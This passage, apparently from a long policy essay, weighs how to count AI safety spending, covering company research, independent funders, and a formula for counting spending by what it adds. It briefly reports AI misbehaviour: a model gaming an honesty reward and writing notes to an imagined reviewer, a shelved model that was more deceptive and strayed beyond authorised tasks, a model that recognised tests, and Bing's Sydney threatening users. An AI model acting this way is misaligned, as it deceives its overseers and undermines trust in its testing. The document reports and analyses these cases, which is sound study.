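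The access argument is therefore strong for research on how companies train their models and on unreleased models, and a tally that leaves out all company research will miss most of that work. The argument gives weaker support to the claim that safety research in general has to happen inside companies.

### From a finding to a product

A safety finding reduces risk only if someone acts on it. An outside researcher has to publish the finding, and then company staff have to read it, believe it and get permission to change the model. A researcher inside the company can talk directly to the people training the model. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that safety research wasn't enough without an organisation that could quickly apply it to real systems. Its staff were also aware that this depends on staying near the frontier. *The Checklist*, a plan by one of its safety researchers, lists getting enough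 computing power and avoiding a botched training run among the conditions for doing any safety work.

The prospect of direct influence also attracts people from organisations that fund safety work. In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was moving from the field's largest funder to help design Claude's character and the document that sets it out. Anthropic's staff write that document, though people at foundations can comment on it.

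The clearest examples of influence are small decisions made during training. In February 2026 Anthropic's staff noticed that a model called Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. They discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for repair. Outsiders could not have done either. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings, however, and Anthropic suspects that such flaws in the process contributed to the break-ins that summer.

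OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra had a larger commercial effect. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved it after internal safety tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The decision is good evidence for the influence argument because the company's own testing stopped a planned release.

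OpenAI's handling of another Astra model counts against the influence argument. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that the model was extremely good at hacking. Researchers testing it then found that about half the time it could tell it was in a test, so its good behaviour proved little. They told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. In these two cases, a clear failure stopped a release but an inconclusive result didn't. If that pattern is general, it seriously limits the influence argument, because tests become less conclusive as models get better at recognising them.

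AI companies also respond to outside organisations and to accidents, not only to their own safety researchers. Anthropic tightened its testing practices partly in response to an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute had found in its own tests, and it began looking for incidents of its own because OpenAI had disclosed one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause model training.

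### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay to its next model is harder to interpret. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

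The company has also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to alignment, security and monitoring teams, and more than 100 others are on their way, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Amodei concedes that this research will make up some of the lost time.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the group's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. The estimate is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of the delay, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because researchers can keep improving their methods while the large run waits. Lifland expects more from Anthropic's other commitment,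 an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If the company did this for every model, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and he and Lifland could both be right. Amodei was comparing the delay with the few months that usually separate the leading American companies, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous systems will arrive. Lifland's estimate also leaves out what the company does with the time. If stronger security prevents someone from stealing the model's weights, the benefit could be large even though dangerous systems arrive only slightly later.

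Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for investors. As the writer concedes, a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the world needed predictable and verifiable slowdowns instead of "ad hoc decisions".

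The delay is weaker evidence for the influence argument than the shelving of GPT-6.1. Amodei described a decision to adopt a higher standard but didn't name a research result that led to it. The delay shows that safety concerns can alter a company's schedule, but not that a particular piece of safety research did so. The 14-day rule also depends on the distinction that estimators find difficult. Safety research is exempt from the rule, so Anthropic now has to decide which of its projects count as safety work in order to know who may use a new model.

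### Money and staff that grants can't match

Companies can also spend on a scale that philanthropists can't. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market listing, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. That is more than 40 times the total grants Manifund expects from its 13 funders in 2026. Nearly all of Anthropic's employees are now millionaires, so a nonprofit that wants to hire one can't match their pay. 80,000 Hours adds that researchers inside AI companies have more computing power, better experimental infrastructure and stronger collaborators.

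At the $600,000 per person that McAleese used for Anthropic in 2023, the company's transfer of 100 engineers to safety and security costs roughly $60 million a year. That is almost as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round for 2026, and 100 people is three times the planned size of FAR.AI's whole research team. Anthropic reassigned people it already employed, whereas grantmakers would have had to find an organisation able to hire them.

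But not everyone a company reassigns is doing safety work. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Most definitions of safety work include protecting model weights from theft, but keeping a paid service running is ordinary business. Anyone applying the content rule would have to separate the two and count the engineers for only part of the year, since most teams had returned to their earlier work by early summer.

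The larger problem with the scale argument is that a company's wealth shows how much it could spend on safety, not how much it does. The Week quotes a New York Times writer's prediction that Anthropic will use the money from its listing to buy more computing power so that it can reach recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors) before its rivals. A content rule would count only the share spent on safety research. The rest still matters to 80,000 Hours, whose main argument against working at these companies is that most jobs there speed up the development of dangerous systems. A tally of safety spending doesn't subtract that harm, so it doesn't measure whether a company makes the world safer.

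### Revenue forgone

Companies sometimes give up revenue for safety. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. Amodei has said that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. In the November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". Economists count this as a real cost, so a company that gives up $100 million in sales to make a model safer has sacrificed as much as one that spends $100 million on researchers.

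The first difficulty is estimating the amount. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $16.9 billion, or $1.3 billion a week. If the pretraining delay eventually costs it 1% of six weeks' revenue at that rate, the loss is about $78 million. At 10%, the loss is about $780 million, more than every funder in Manifund's table gave in 2025. No one outside the company can tell which figure is closer, and the company itself can only guess, because the answer depends on what its rivals would have released in the meantime.

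The cost could even be negative. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches cautions that a major index was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it. Still, investors evidently didn't see the delay as a heavy loss. Better security for the weights also protects the company's most valuable property as well as the public.

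Counting forgone revenue would also produce odd comparisons. The larger a company's sales, the more it would appear to spend on safety each time it waited a week, so Anthropic would get far more credit in 2026 than in 2022 for the same restraint. A fair count would also have to include the income that other people give up for safety. None of the published tallies includes the extra pay a researcher gives up by staying at a nonprofit when a company would pay twice as much.

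It makes more sense to leave forgone revenue out of spending totals and report each delay separately, with its length, the reason and any estimate of its effect. Costs that a company actually pays can still count. One example is the computing for the three days of training that Anthropic discarded in February, although even this spending had a mixed purpose, because a model that cheats is also a worse product.

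## The case for counting only independent organisations

People who would count only independent organisations think it matters who employs the researchers. Some think company research is useful but needs a counterweight, while others think it does more harm than good.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* sets out the milder view. The fund, a nonprofit that makes grants for technical research, policy work and training, wrote it soon after the Frontier Model Forum announced a $10 million research fund in October 2023. It credits DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with significant safety research, but argues that companies have incentives to speed up AI development for their investors and, when they do reduce risk, to prefer solutions that improve their finances. It adds that they may play down catastrophic risks, or overstate their ability to manage them,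 to sell products.

Commercial incentives can affect a company's safety work even when everyone is honest. A safety team with time for only one project could build a filter that lets the company sell a model to hospitals, or investigate whether models of that kind are safe to sell at all. Both projects are safety work, but only the filter would bring in customers.

The fund gives three further reasons for paying outside researchers. They may be more comfortable disagreeing with companies in public. They can also work on subjects the fund says companies neglect, such as alignment theory and the inner workings of small models, although that claim would need to be checked against published papers. Finally, nonprofits and universities train newcomers, while companies mostly fund established researchers.

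Outside research also costs less per researcher. *A qualitative case for LTFF*, an appeal for the Long-Term Future Fund, gives balancing the influence of AI companies as one reason to support the fund. It estimates that $1 million pays for about 10 years of one person's work. At the $600,000 a year that McAleese assumed for Anthropic in 2023, it would pay for less than two years. Counting dollars therefore makes outside research look smaller than counting researchers would.

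Both funds were asking for donations when they made these arguments. The arguments also do not show that company research should be excluded, because a tally could meet the funds' concern by reporting company and independent spending separately.

### The argument that company safety research does harm

Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, makes that stronger argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Part of Ellen's argument is that safety researchers can't invent general methods of containing AI models as fast as other engineers make the models more complex. Ellen also argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies sell them, and that studying a dangerous ability can give colleagues ideas for building it.

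The rest of the argument is that managers can tell a safety researcher to do work the researcher never signed up for, and the researcher has to comply or risk dismissal. Ellen expects competition to push managers in that direction and points to Anthropic's pitch to investors that it would build a model 10 times more capable. The post's only example of managers redirecting safety staff is a second-hand rumour that Ellen couldn't confirm. But managers do have this power. In 2026 Anthropic used it in the other direction, moving engineers from capabilities work to alignment and security, and nobody outside the company could stop it from moving them back.

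Ellen also argues that long hours among equally well-paid colleagues make it hard to keep a clear view of safety. The financial part of this problem has grown since 2024 as Anthropic's shares have gained value. A researcher who holds $3 million in shares and publishes a finding that lowers the price by 10% loses $300,000. But investors don't always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its training delay.

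Shared belief may affect judgement as much as money does. According to The Week, a former employee told the Washington Post that many staff think it is responsible for Anthropic to acquire more power because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an NDTV opinion column, reports that other former employees said colleagues found the company's view of existential risk hard to contradict. These are a few people's impressions, but they describe a pressure that a check for financial conflicts of interest would miss.

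Finally, Ellen accuses companies of safety-washing, arguing that looking serious about safety helps them recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers. An outsider with enough information could catch a company that relabels ordinary work as safety research. But the accusation also covers genuine safety research, because a company can use the credit for it to hire people who then speed up AI development, so classifying research by its content can't settle the objection.

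The recruiting claim has some support. Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours that it recommended engineering jobs at AI companies. The charity removed one software engineering job from its list, which looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement, but kept most of the others. It replied that working at these companies can be the best career step for some people, even in jobs unrelated to safety.

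Another commenter replied that if a safety-minded person turns down such a job, somebody less skilled and less worried will take it. Ellen answered that careers charities influence more than one person's choice. If they stopped recommending AI companies, a whole community might see the need to restrict those companies. Ellen's case is strongest as advice to a movement about whom to endorse. It would be odd as an accounting rule, because it implies that some safety spending should count as negative, and Ellen gives no way to calculate the amount.

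### Four ways a company can influence research

Employees of a company are subject to all the pressures that Ellen describes, but most organisations that a counting rule has to classify are subject to only some. A company can influence research through money, governance, staff ties and access to its models, and each works differently.

Donors can steer a field by limiting which topics are eligible for grants, even if they never ask to see results. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, along with philanthropists such as Jaan Tallinn. The fund's first round offered grants only for research on deployed versions of the most advanced models, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This excluded research on small models and theoretical work on alignment.

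A donor that pays an evaluator directly has further influence over it, because the donor can decline to hire it again. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors itself. It warns about auditors with financial ties to their clients, citing Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. The Alignment Project has a similar design, since the UK's AI Security Institute runs the selection. OpenAI announced its gift to the project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, and gave as one reason that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe. A common fund removes the need to please one company, but if companies supply most of the money, they can still shrink the fund together.

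Governance determines who can overrule a researcher, and it can change while the source of the money stays the same. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, originally ran the AI Safety Fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, has managed the fund directly since then. A tally that sorts grants by payer would miss this move from an independent administrator to an industry one.

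Anthropic's main internal safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint and remove directors and whose members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. In *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (Vox, 2023), Anthropic's founders said they were handing control of the board to experts with only a limited financial interest in the company's success. But the seven founders now hold 50.1% of the voting rights through a special class of shares, according to NDTV, and each is worth about $20 billion. The trust has not yet publicly overruled them, so its strength is unproven.

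Governance can also affect what staff say after they leave. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post, relays a critic's report that Anthropic's severance agreements once contained concealed clauses forbidding former staff to disparage the company. The critic says Anthropic backed off after the public criticised OpenAI for a similar practice. Such clauses would silence the people best placed to say whether managers had suppressed a finding.

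Staff ties are harder to see in a budget. Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, in 2019 and led a team there that studied the importance of AI risk, before moving to Anthropic. Carlsmith showed the post about the move to both organisations' communications teams before publishing it, while making clear that the opinions were personal. That is a normal courtesy, and there is no sign that either team changed anything. But a grantmaker who hopes to make the same move has a reason to be wary of funding the company's critics, and outsiders couldn't detect this from a list of grants. But staff ties also produce well-informed critics, several of whom used to work for the companies they criticise.

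Access to models affects what outsiders can study and what they can publish. Anthropic, for example, redacted the most important evidence from METR's report. Evaluators who want to be invited back also have a reason to be tactful, though METR doesn't seem to have held back. It publicly questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk report, a subject Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It also found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, a finding that the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) describes as support for the company's critics.

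Few people who value independent research would want a rule that excluded every organisation with any of the four ties, because it would leave out METR's work at Anthropic, the Alignment Project's grants and part of FAR.AI's research. Governance is a more useful test, because a company that can dismiss the researchers or block publication doesn't need the other three kinds of influence. A tally could count an organisation as independent if no AI company has that power over it, and list its other ties.

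### The 2026 dispute over Anthropic

Safety-washing became a prominent public charge against Anthropic in 2026, and some of the accusers had been on good terms with the company. For most of its five years, Anthropic regarded people working on AI safety as some of its closest allies, according to Nolan's Fortune article *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). Most of its early employees came from that community.

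One source of the dispute was a change in February to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company will slow development or strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic removed a commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures were inadequate, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she also criticises the first version of the policy, which she thinks focused on future catastrophes and neglected present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors. Many of Anthropic's other critics give priority to future catastrophes.

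In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Amodei then published the essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. In 2024 Ellen wrote of knowing no company researcher who had decided to blow the whistle, and a commenter predicted that some would when the danger came closer. Coxon's resignation fits that prediction fairly well. Working inside the company gave Coxon's warning much of its weight, but Coxon had to leave to campaign freely.

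The widest attack came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that improves itself. At least 80 people signed it on the day it appeared, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The signatories include the heads of several dedicated safety organisations, including Nate Soares of MIRI and Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

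Some of the signatories have interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face. Igor Babuschkin, who now runs another AI company, co-founded xAI, a rival of Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, signed alongside safety researchers and AI ethicists. Being independent of Anthropic doesn't make someone neutral about it, but the coalition is so broad that one commercial motive is unlikely to explain the statement.

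The first of the Center for AI Safety's three charges is that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage. This is largely accurate, since the company's investor filing describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed, called this boasting "in private", but the filing is public and also warns of catastrophic risks.

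The second charge, that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, is also accurate. The company delayed its next large training run less than two weeks after the statement appeared, so it still sometimes slows down, but now at its own discretion.

The third charge is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which leaked in October, doesn't settle the matter. Mowshowitz judged it stronger than a rival bill in Congress in some ways and weaker in others. He didn't think it was clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. He concluded that Anthropic can be the best of the available companies and still not be good enough.

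On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on self-improving AI. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew to more than 5,000 staff. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wanted a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety, and that it remained true to its vision.

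The two sides disagree mainly about strategy. *AISN #85*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes a choice between persuading developers to stop advancing AI and keeping the most responsible ones in the lead. People who favour the second approach have good reason to count Anthropic's safety research, because it is part of what makes the company a responsible leader. But people who want development to stop can accept all the results of that research and still think it helps to justify the race.

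Reporters and commentators have defended the companies' warnings as sincere. Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concludes that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". Researchers without company ties are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent.

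This is a good answer to people who think the warnings are only marketing, but it doesn't answer Ellen's charge, because a sincere company gains just as much from its reputation for safety. Albergotti quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but accuses the company of "tractability washing", meaning that by continuing to build, it makes the problem look solvable. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, similarly argues in *Anthropic delenda est* that Anthropic has popularised the idea that superintelligence can be built safely, though nobody yet knows whether it can.

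### Objections to an independent-only rule

Organisations outside the companies also depend on their funders. A nonprofit that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder in Manifund's table, is free of company control but may still avoid projects that funder dislikes.

Coefficient Giving says that many of the groups it most strongly supports want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. If a group caps Good Ventures at half of its budget, every dollar from another donor makes room for one more from Good Ventures, so losing another donor's gift can cost the group twice that amount. Coefficient has sometimes offered formal matching grants to encourage groups to find other donors. FAR.AI's 2025 funding, most of which came from Good Ventures, is an example of how hard it can be to find them. Some of the newer donors made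 their fortunes in AI companies, so taking their money also complicates a group's independence.

Methods developed outside a company can also end up in its products. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that technical safety advances, wherever the researchers work, sometimes leave people less safe by helping companies release products sooner. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund notes in favour of outside research that companies have adopted some of its methods. Ellen's objection that safety research speeds up commercial AI therefore applies to much independent research too.

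Counting only independent organisations would also drop everything in McAleese's separate estimate for the companies, including much of the work closest to the models people use. A Vox reporter watched some of that work in 2023, when Evan Hubinger was planning the deceptive version of Claude. Jared Kaplan warned Hubinger not to assume that the deception would survive standard training, and said that either outcome would be interesting. Kaplan wasn't pressing for a comforting answer, although the exchange isn't strong evidence of how managers behave in general, because the reporter was in the room.

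The rule would also divide single pieces of work awkwardly. If Anthropic's engineers spent a year adapting one of Redwood Research's control methods to Claude, the rule would count Redwood's work inventing the method but not Anthropic's work adapting it.

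## The case for counting by what the money changes

If funding is counted by what it changes, a dollar counts to the extent that it adds useful safety work that would not otherwise exist, and the employer and the label are only clues to that. Anthropic spent a year adapting Redwood's method. If it needed the method before it could sell Claude to banks, it would have paid for the work anyway, and the spending added little to the world's safety research.

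### The formula and an example

As a formula, the view is:

Counted spending = (spending × relevant share × additional share) − capabilities offset

The relevant share is the part of the work that bears on serious harm from AI. The additional share is the part of that relevant work that nobody would have done without the money. The capabilities offset is a deduction for any progress the work makes towards more capable AI, measured as the safety spending needed to make up for it. The offset, like the credit for safety work, includes only what would not have happened anyway.

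The three teams in this example and their numbers are invented. A company team spends $20 million a year, half on preventing serious harm and half on preventing embarrassing chatbot answers. The company would have paid for 70% of the work on serious harm anyway because customers ask for it, and the team's methods also make the product more useful. A university group spends $8 million, mostly on making today's medical and industrial systems reliable. Only a quarter of its work bears on serious harm, but hardly anyone else would pay for that quarter. A nonprofit spends $5 million, nearly all of it on preventing serious harm, and other donors would have covered a fifth of that work.

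| Invented figures, $ million | Company team | University group | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| After the relevant share (50%, 25%, 90%) | 10 | 2 | 4.5 |
| After the additional share (30%, 90%, 80%) | 3 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| After the offset ($2m, $0.1m, $0.2m) | 1 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

The company team spends the most and the nonprofit the least. Adjusting for relevance moves the nonprofit above the university group, and adjusting for additional work moves it above the company team as well. The offset then moves the company team to last place. After these adjustments, $6.1 million of the three teams' $33 million in spending counts.

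A score can also be negative. With an offset of $4 million, the company team would score minus $1 million, which is how Ellen's argument against taking safety jobs at AI companies would appear in the formula.

### How much academia adds

The relevant share matters most for research that nobody labels as AI safety. Farquhar's 2017 estimate left out computer scientists who worked on verification for other reasons. A rough model posted on a forum for effective altruists around 2020 was an attempt to include such people. It put the contribution of academics in neighbouring fields at about the same level as that of people who work explicitly on AI safety, if not higher.

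The model starts from an estimated 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists who work on AI. Some of them study short-term safety, meaning the reliability of existing systems, and some capabilities research overlaps with that. Robustness is a good example, because a system that random noise can break is both unsafe and a bad product. Part of this work then carries over to the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI. The author writes the relevant share as:

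(C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research devoted to capabilities, and S is the share devoted to short-term safety. CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety, and SL is the share of short-term safety research that also helps with the long-term problem. Suppose, for illustration, that C is 90%, S is 2%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.65%, or about 585 people in a field of 90,000.

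The author next assumes that a unit of this academic work is worth 80% less than a unit of explicit work on the long-term problem. Critics of academia point to its paperwork, pressure to publish quickly and conformity. After this discount, the 585 people in the illustration are worth about 117 explicit safety researchers, a large number for the time. By comparison, the author counted 94 people who had posted on the main online forum for alignment research since late 2018, and knew of 37 who worked on alignment full-time. The model leaves out industry and doesn't account for academia's advantages, such as experienced supervisors and access to government money.

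Several commenters thought 80% was too small a discount. One argued that alignment needs focused attention and that people working on something else will rarely solve its central problems. This commenter guessed that explicit safety researchers were doing about 70% of the work by value, which implies a much larger discount. The commenter also noted that the author's list of nine useful academic contributions covered two decades, and named two contributions by explicit safety researchers in a single year that seemed more important. The author replied that the nine were only convenient examples.

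Another commenter could believe that research done without the long-term problem in mind is worth 10% less, or 98% less. At 98%, the 585 academics would be worth about 12 explicit safety researchers. A further objection was that mainstream AI research mostly helps capabilities, or helps capabilities and safety equally, while explicit safety research mostly helps safety. That would mean a larger offset for academia in the formula.

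The author came to think that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound, which seems fair. The model is good evidence that academia contributes something, but it is too imprecise to show whether that contribution amounts to 12 researchers or 117. It also gives little evidence about how much of this research depends on AI safety donors. Most of it would go ahead without them, so counting it makes the field look less neglected, but those donors shouldn't get credit for it.

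### Work that companies would pay for anyway

Companies have commercial reasons to do some safety research themselves. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sort these reasons into reputation, regulation and usefulness. Training on human feedback serves all three, because it makes chatbots less offensive, less likely to break the law and much more helpful. Robustness lets a company sell AI for surgery or driving, where mistakes can cause serious harm. Both therefore have a low additional share.

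They expected three kinds of research to progress slowly without money from governments, philanthropists or universities. The first is building "model organisms", simple AI systems that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned in order to study them. This work brings a company little revenue, may alarm the public, and could create legal liability by proving that the company knew of a danger. The second is multi-agent safety, which concerns harm from several AI systems interacting, where it is hard to say whose product was at fault. The third is safety by design, the search for kinds of AI that are safer from the start, such as systems that come with mathematical proofs about their behaviour. This search may take many years to produce useful results.

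Part of this pattern is familiar in economics. No single company has much reason to pay for a theoretical result that applies to every AI system, because the result benefits all developers, whereas a fix that stops one company's chatbot from insulting people benefits mainly that company.

Predictions based on incentives can still be wrong. Anthropic's 2026 experiment with 80 flawed training environments was large-scale model organism research. Delaney and colleagues had noted that Anthropic researchers pioneered this approach and might continue it despite the general incentives against it. They left company leaders' values out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how those values would affect research priorities.

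Interpretability is the most disputed case. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use it commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that highly value explanations. One example is mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. He also urged competitors to invest more in interpretability if they didn't want Anthropic to gain that advantage.

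Investors have since valued the interpretability company Goodfire at $1.25 billion in a February 2026 share sale, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). OpenAI later considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer, while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. A donor who funds interpretability today may therefore be paying for some work that investors would have covered.

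The reply is that this demand is recent. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that interpretability had "no commercial value" for about the first four years that Anthropic worked on it. According to CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the company kept a team on it throughout and published the results for others to use. Amodei was answering a question about whether Anthropic's mission was marketing, so he had reason to stress the sacrifice. The research may also have helped the company indirectly, since Delaney and colleagues think impressive interpretability work helps a company recruit. Even so, a dollar spent on interpretability in 2021 probably had a much higher additional share than one spent in 2026, so a single percentage for all years would be wrong for at least one of those two.

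Companies may also pay for a different version of the research from the one that reduces serious risk. One person deploying AI models in hospital radiology clinics told the forum that companies had enormous incentives to make such systems robust and explainable. But the commenter thought that more than 90% of research on explaining AI decisions had very little value for understanding how models work, because it aimed mainly to make users trust them. If that is right, a company's explainability budget is weak evidence of whether anyone would have funded work that could reveal a deceptive model.

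### Safety research that speeds up capabilities

A household robot illustrates the argument for the offset. Nobody will buy a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, so research that fixes the problem also brings the robot to market. If the fix works on weak systems but fails on stronger ones, the research may have helped a company reach the dangerous systems sooner and with too much confidence.

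Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the real case that people in the field have argued about at length. A researcher who led work on it at OpenAI before leaving in 2021 has defended it, arguing that it fixed basic problems researchers had to solve before they could study harder ones, and that later safety methods build on it, a point Anthropic has also made. The researcher also argued that companies would have adopted the method, or a cruder one that worked nearly as well, once they needed it. The researcher's wild guess was that their own work on the method and on early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

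A critic replied that this training was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and its predecessor, GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. The researcher at first found the figure unreasonable, but was happy to accept it as 2% to 5% of all AI investment in 2023, which the critic put at $200 billion to $500 billion. The two still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. The researcher thought 1 to 4 weeks, and the critic thought 8 to 16.

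The two sides disagreed about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users under the name Sydney soon after its launch in 2023. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained it without this kind of human feedback, and took its behaviour as evidence that the method had made ChatGPT commercially viable. Another commenter blamed poor training data. Nobody outside Microsoft could determine the cause, and the size of the offset depends on it.

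Defenders of safety research can't avoid the offset just by saying that someone else would have made the discovery. Another commenter pointed out that if that is true, the safety researchers did no good as well as no harm. The researcher's answer is that having the method earlier let people begin sooner on the problems it doesn't solve. That is a reasonable claim, but it reduces the credit to the time saved, and the same months of faster commercial progress go into the offset.

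The offset also has limits. Safety researchers are a small part of the AI workforce and few of them are trying to speed up AI progress, so their side effects probably account for little of it. Leaving models badly behaved may only delay progress, because companies catch up quickly once someone finds the fix. Most safety research is also much less useful to a product than human feedback was.

Still, Delaney and colleagues suggest that even METR's tests of whether AI can copy itself and survive without help may help people build better AI agents, since developers progress faster with a clear benchmark to aim for. Interpretability has also begun to improve products. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reported that the company had used interpretability in training to halve the rate at which a model made things up. Truthful models are safer and easier to sell, so the improvement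 counts on both sides of the formula.

### Guesses that no accounts can confirm

The formula suits a donor who is deciding where to give, but it is harder to use for a total. If two foundations would each have funded a nonprofit had the other refused, neither grant is additional, and adding up counted spending gives zero for work that exists. If a project needs both foundations' money to go ahead, each grant is fully additional and the total counts the project twice.

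Small changes in the guesses also have large effects. If the imaginary company would have paid for 40% of its team's serious work anyway, instead of 70%, its team's score rises from $1 million to $4 million and the team moves from last place to first. Two well-informed people could easily disagree by that much.

People have tried to estimate these factors for programmes that recruit and train safety researchers. One set of models weights each year of research by the researcher's ability and the relevance of the topic, then compares the expected total with and without the programme. The results range from 4.7 weighted research years per $1 million, for a $9 million student programme, to 29,000, for a $5,200 social event at a machine-learning conference. The modellers present the figures as a starting point for discussion and warn against quoting them out of context. They assume that research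 loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, so one year of research today is worth about six years done eight years from now. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, one year today would be worth less than three months done eight years from now.

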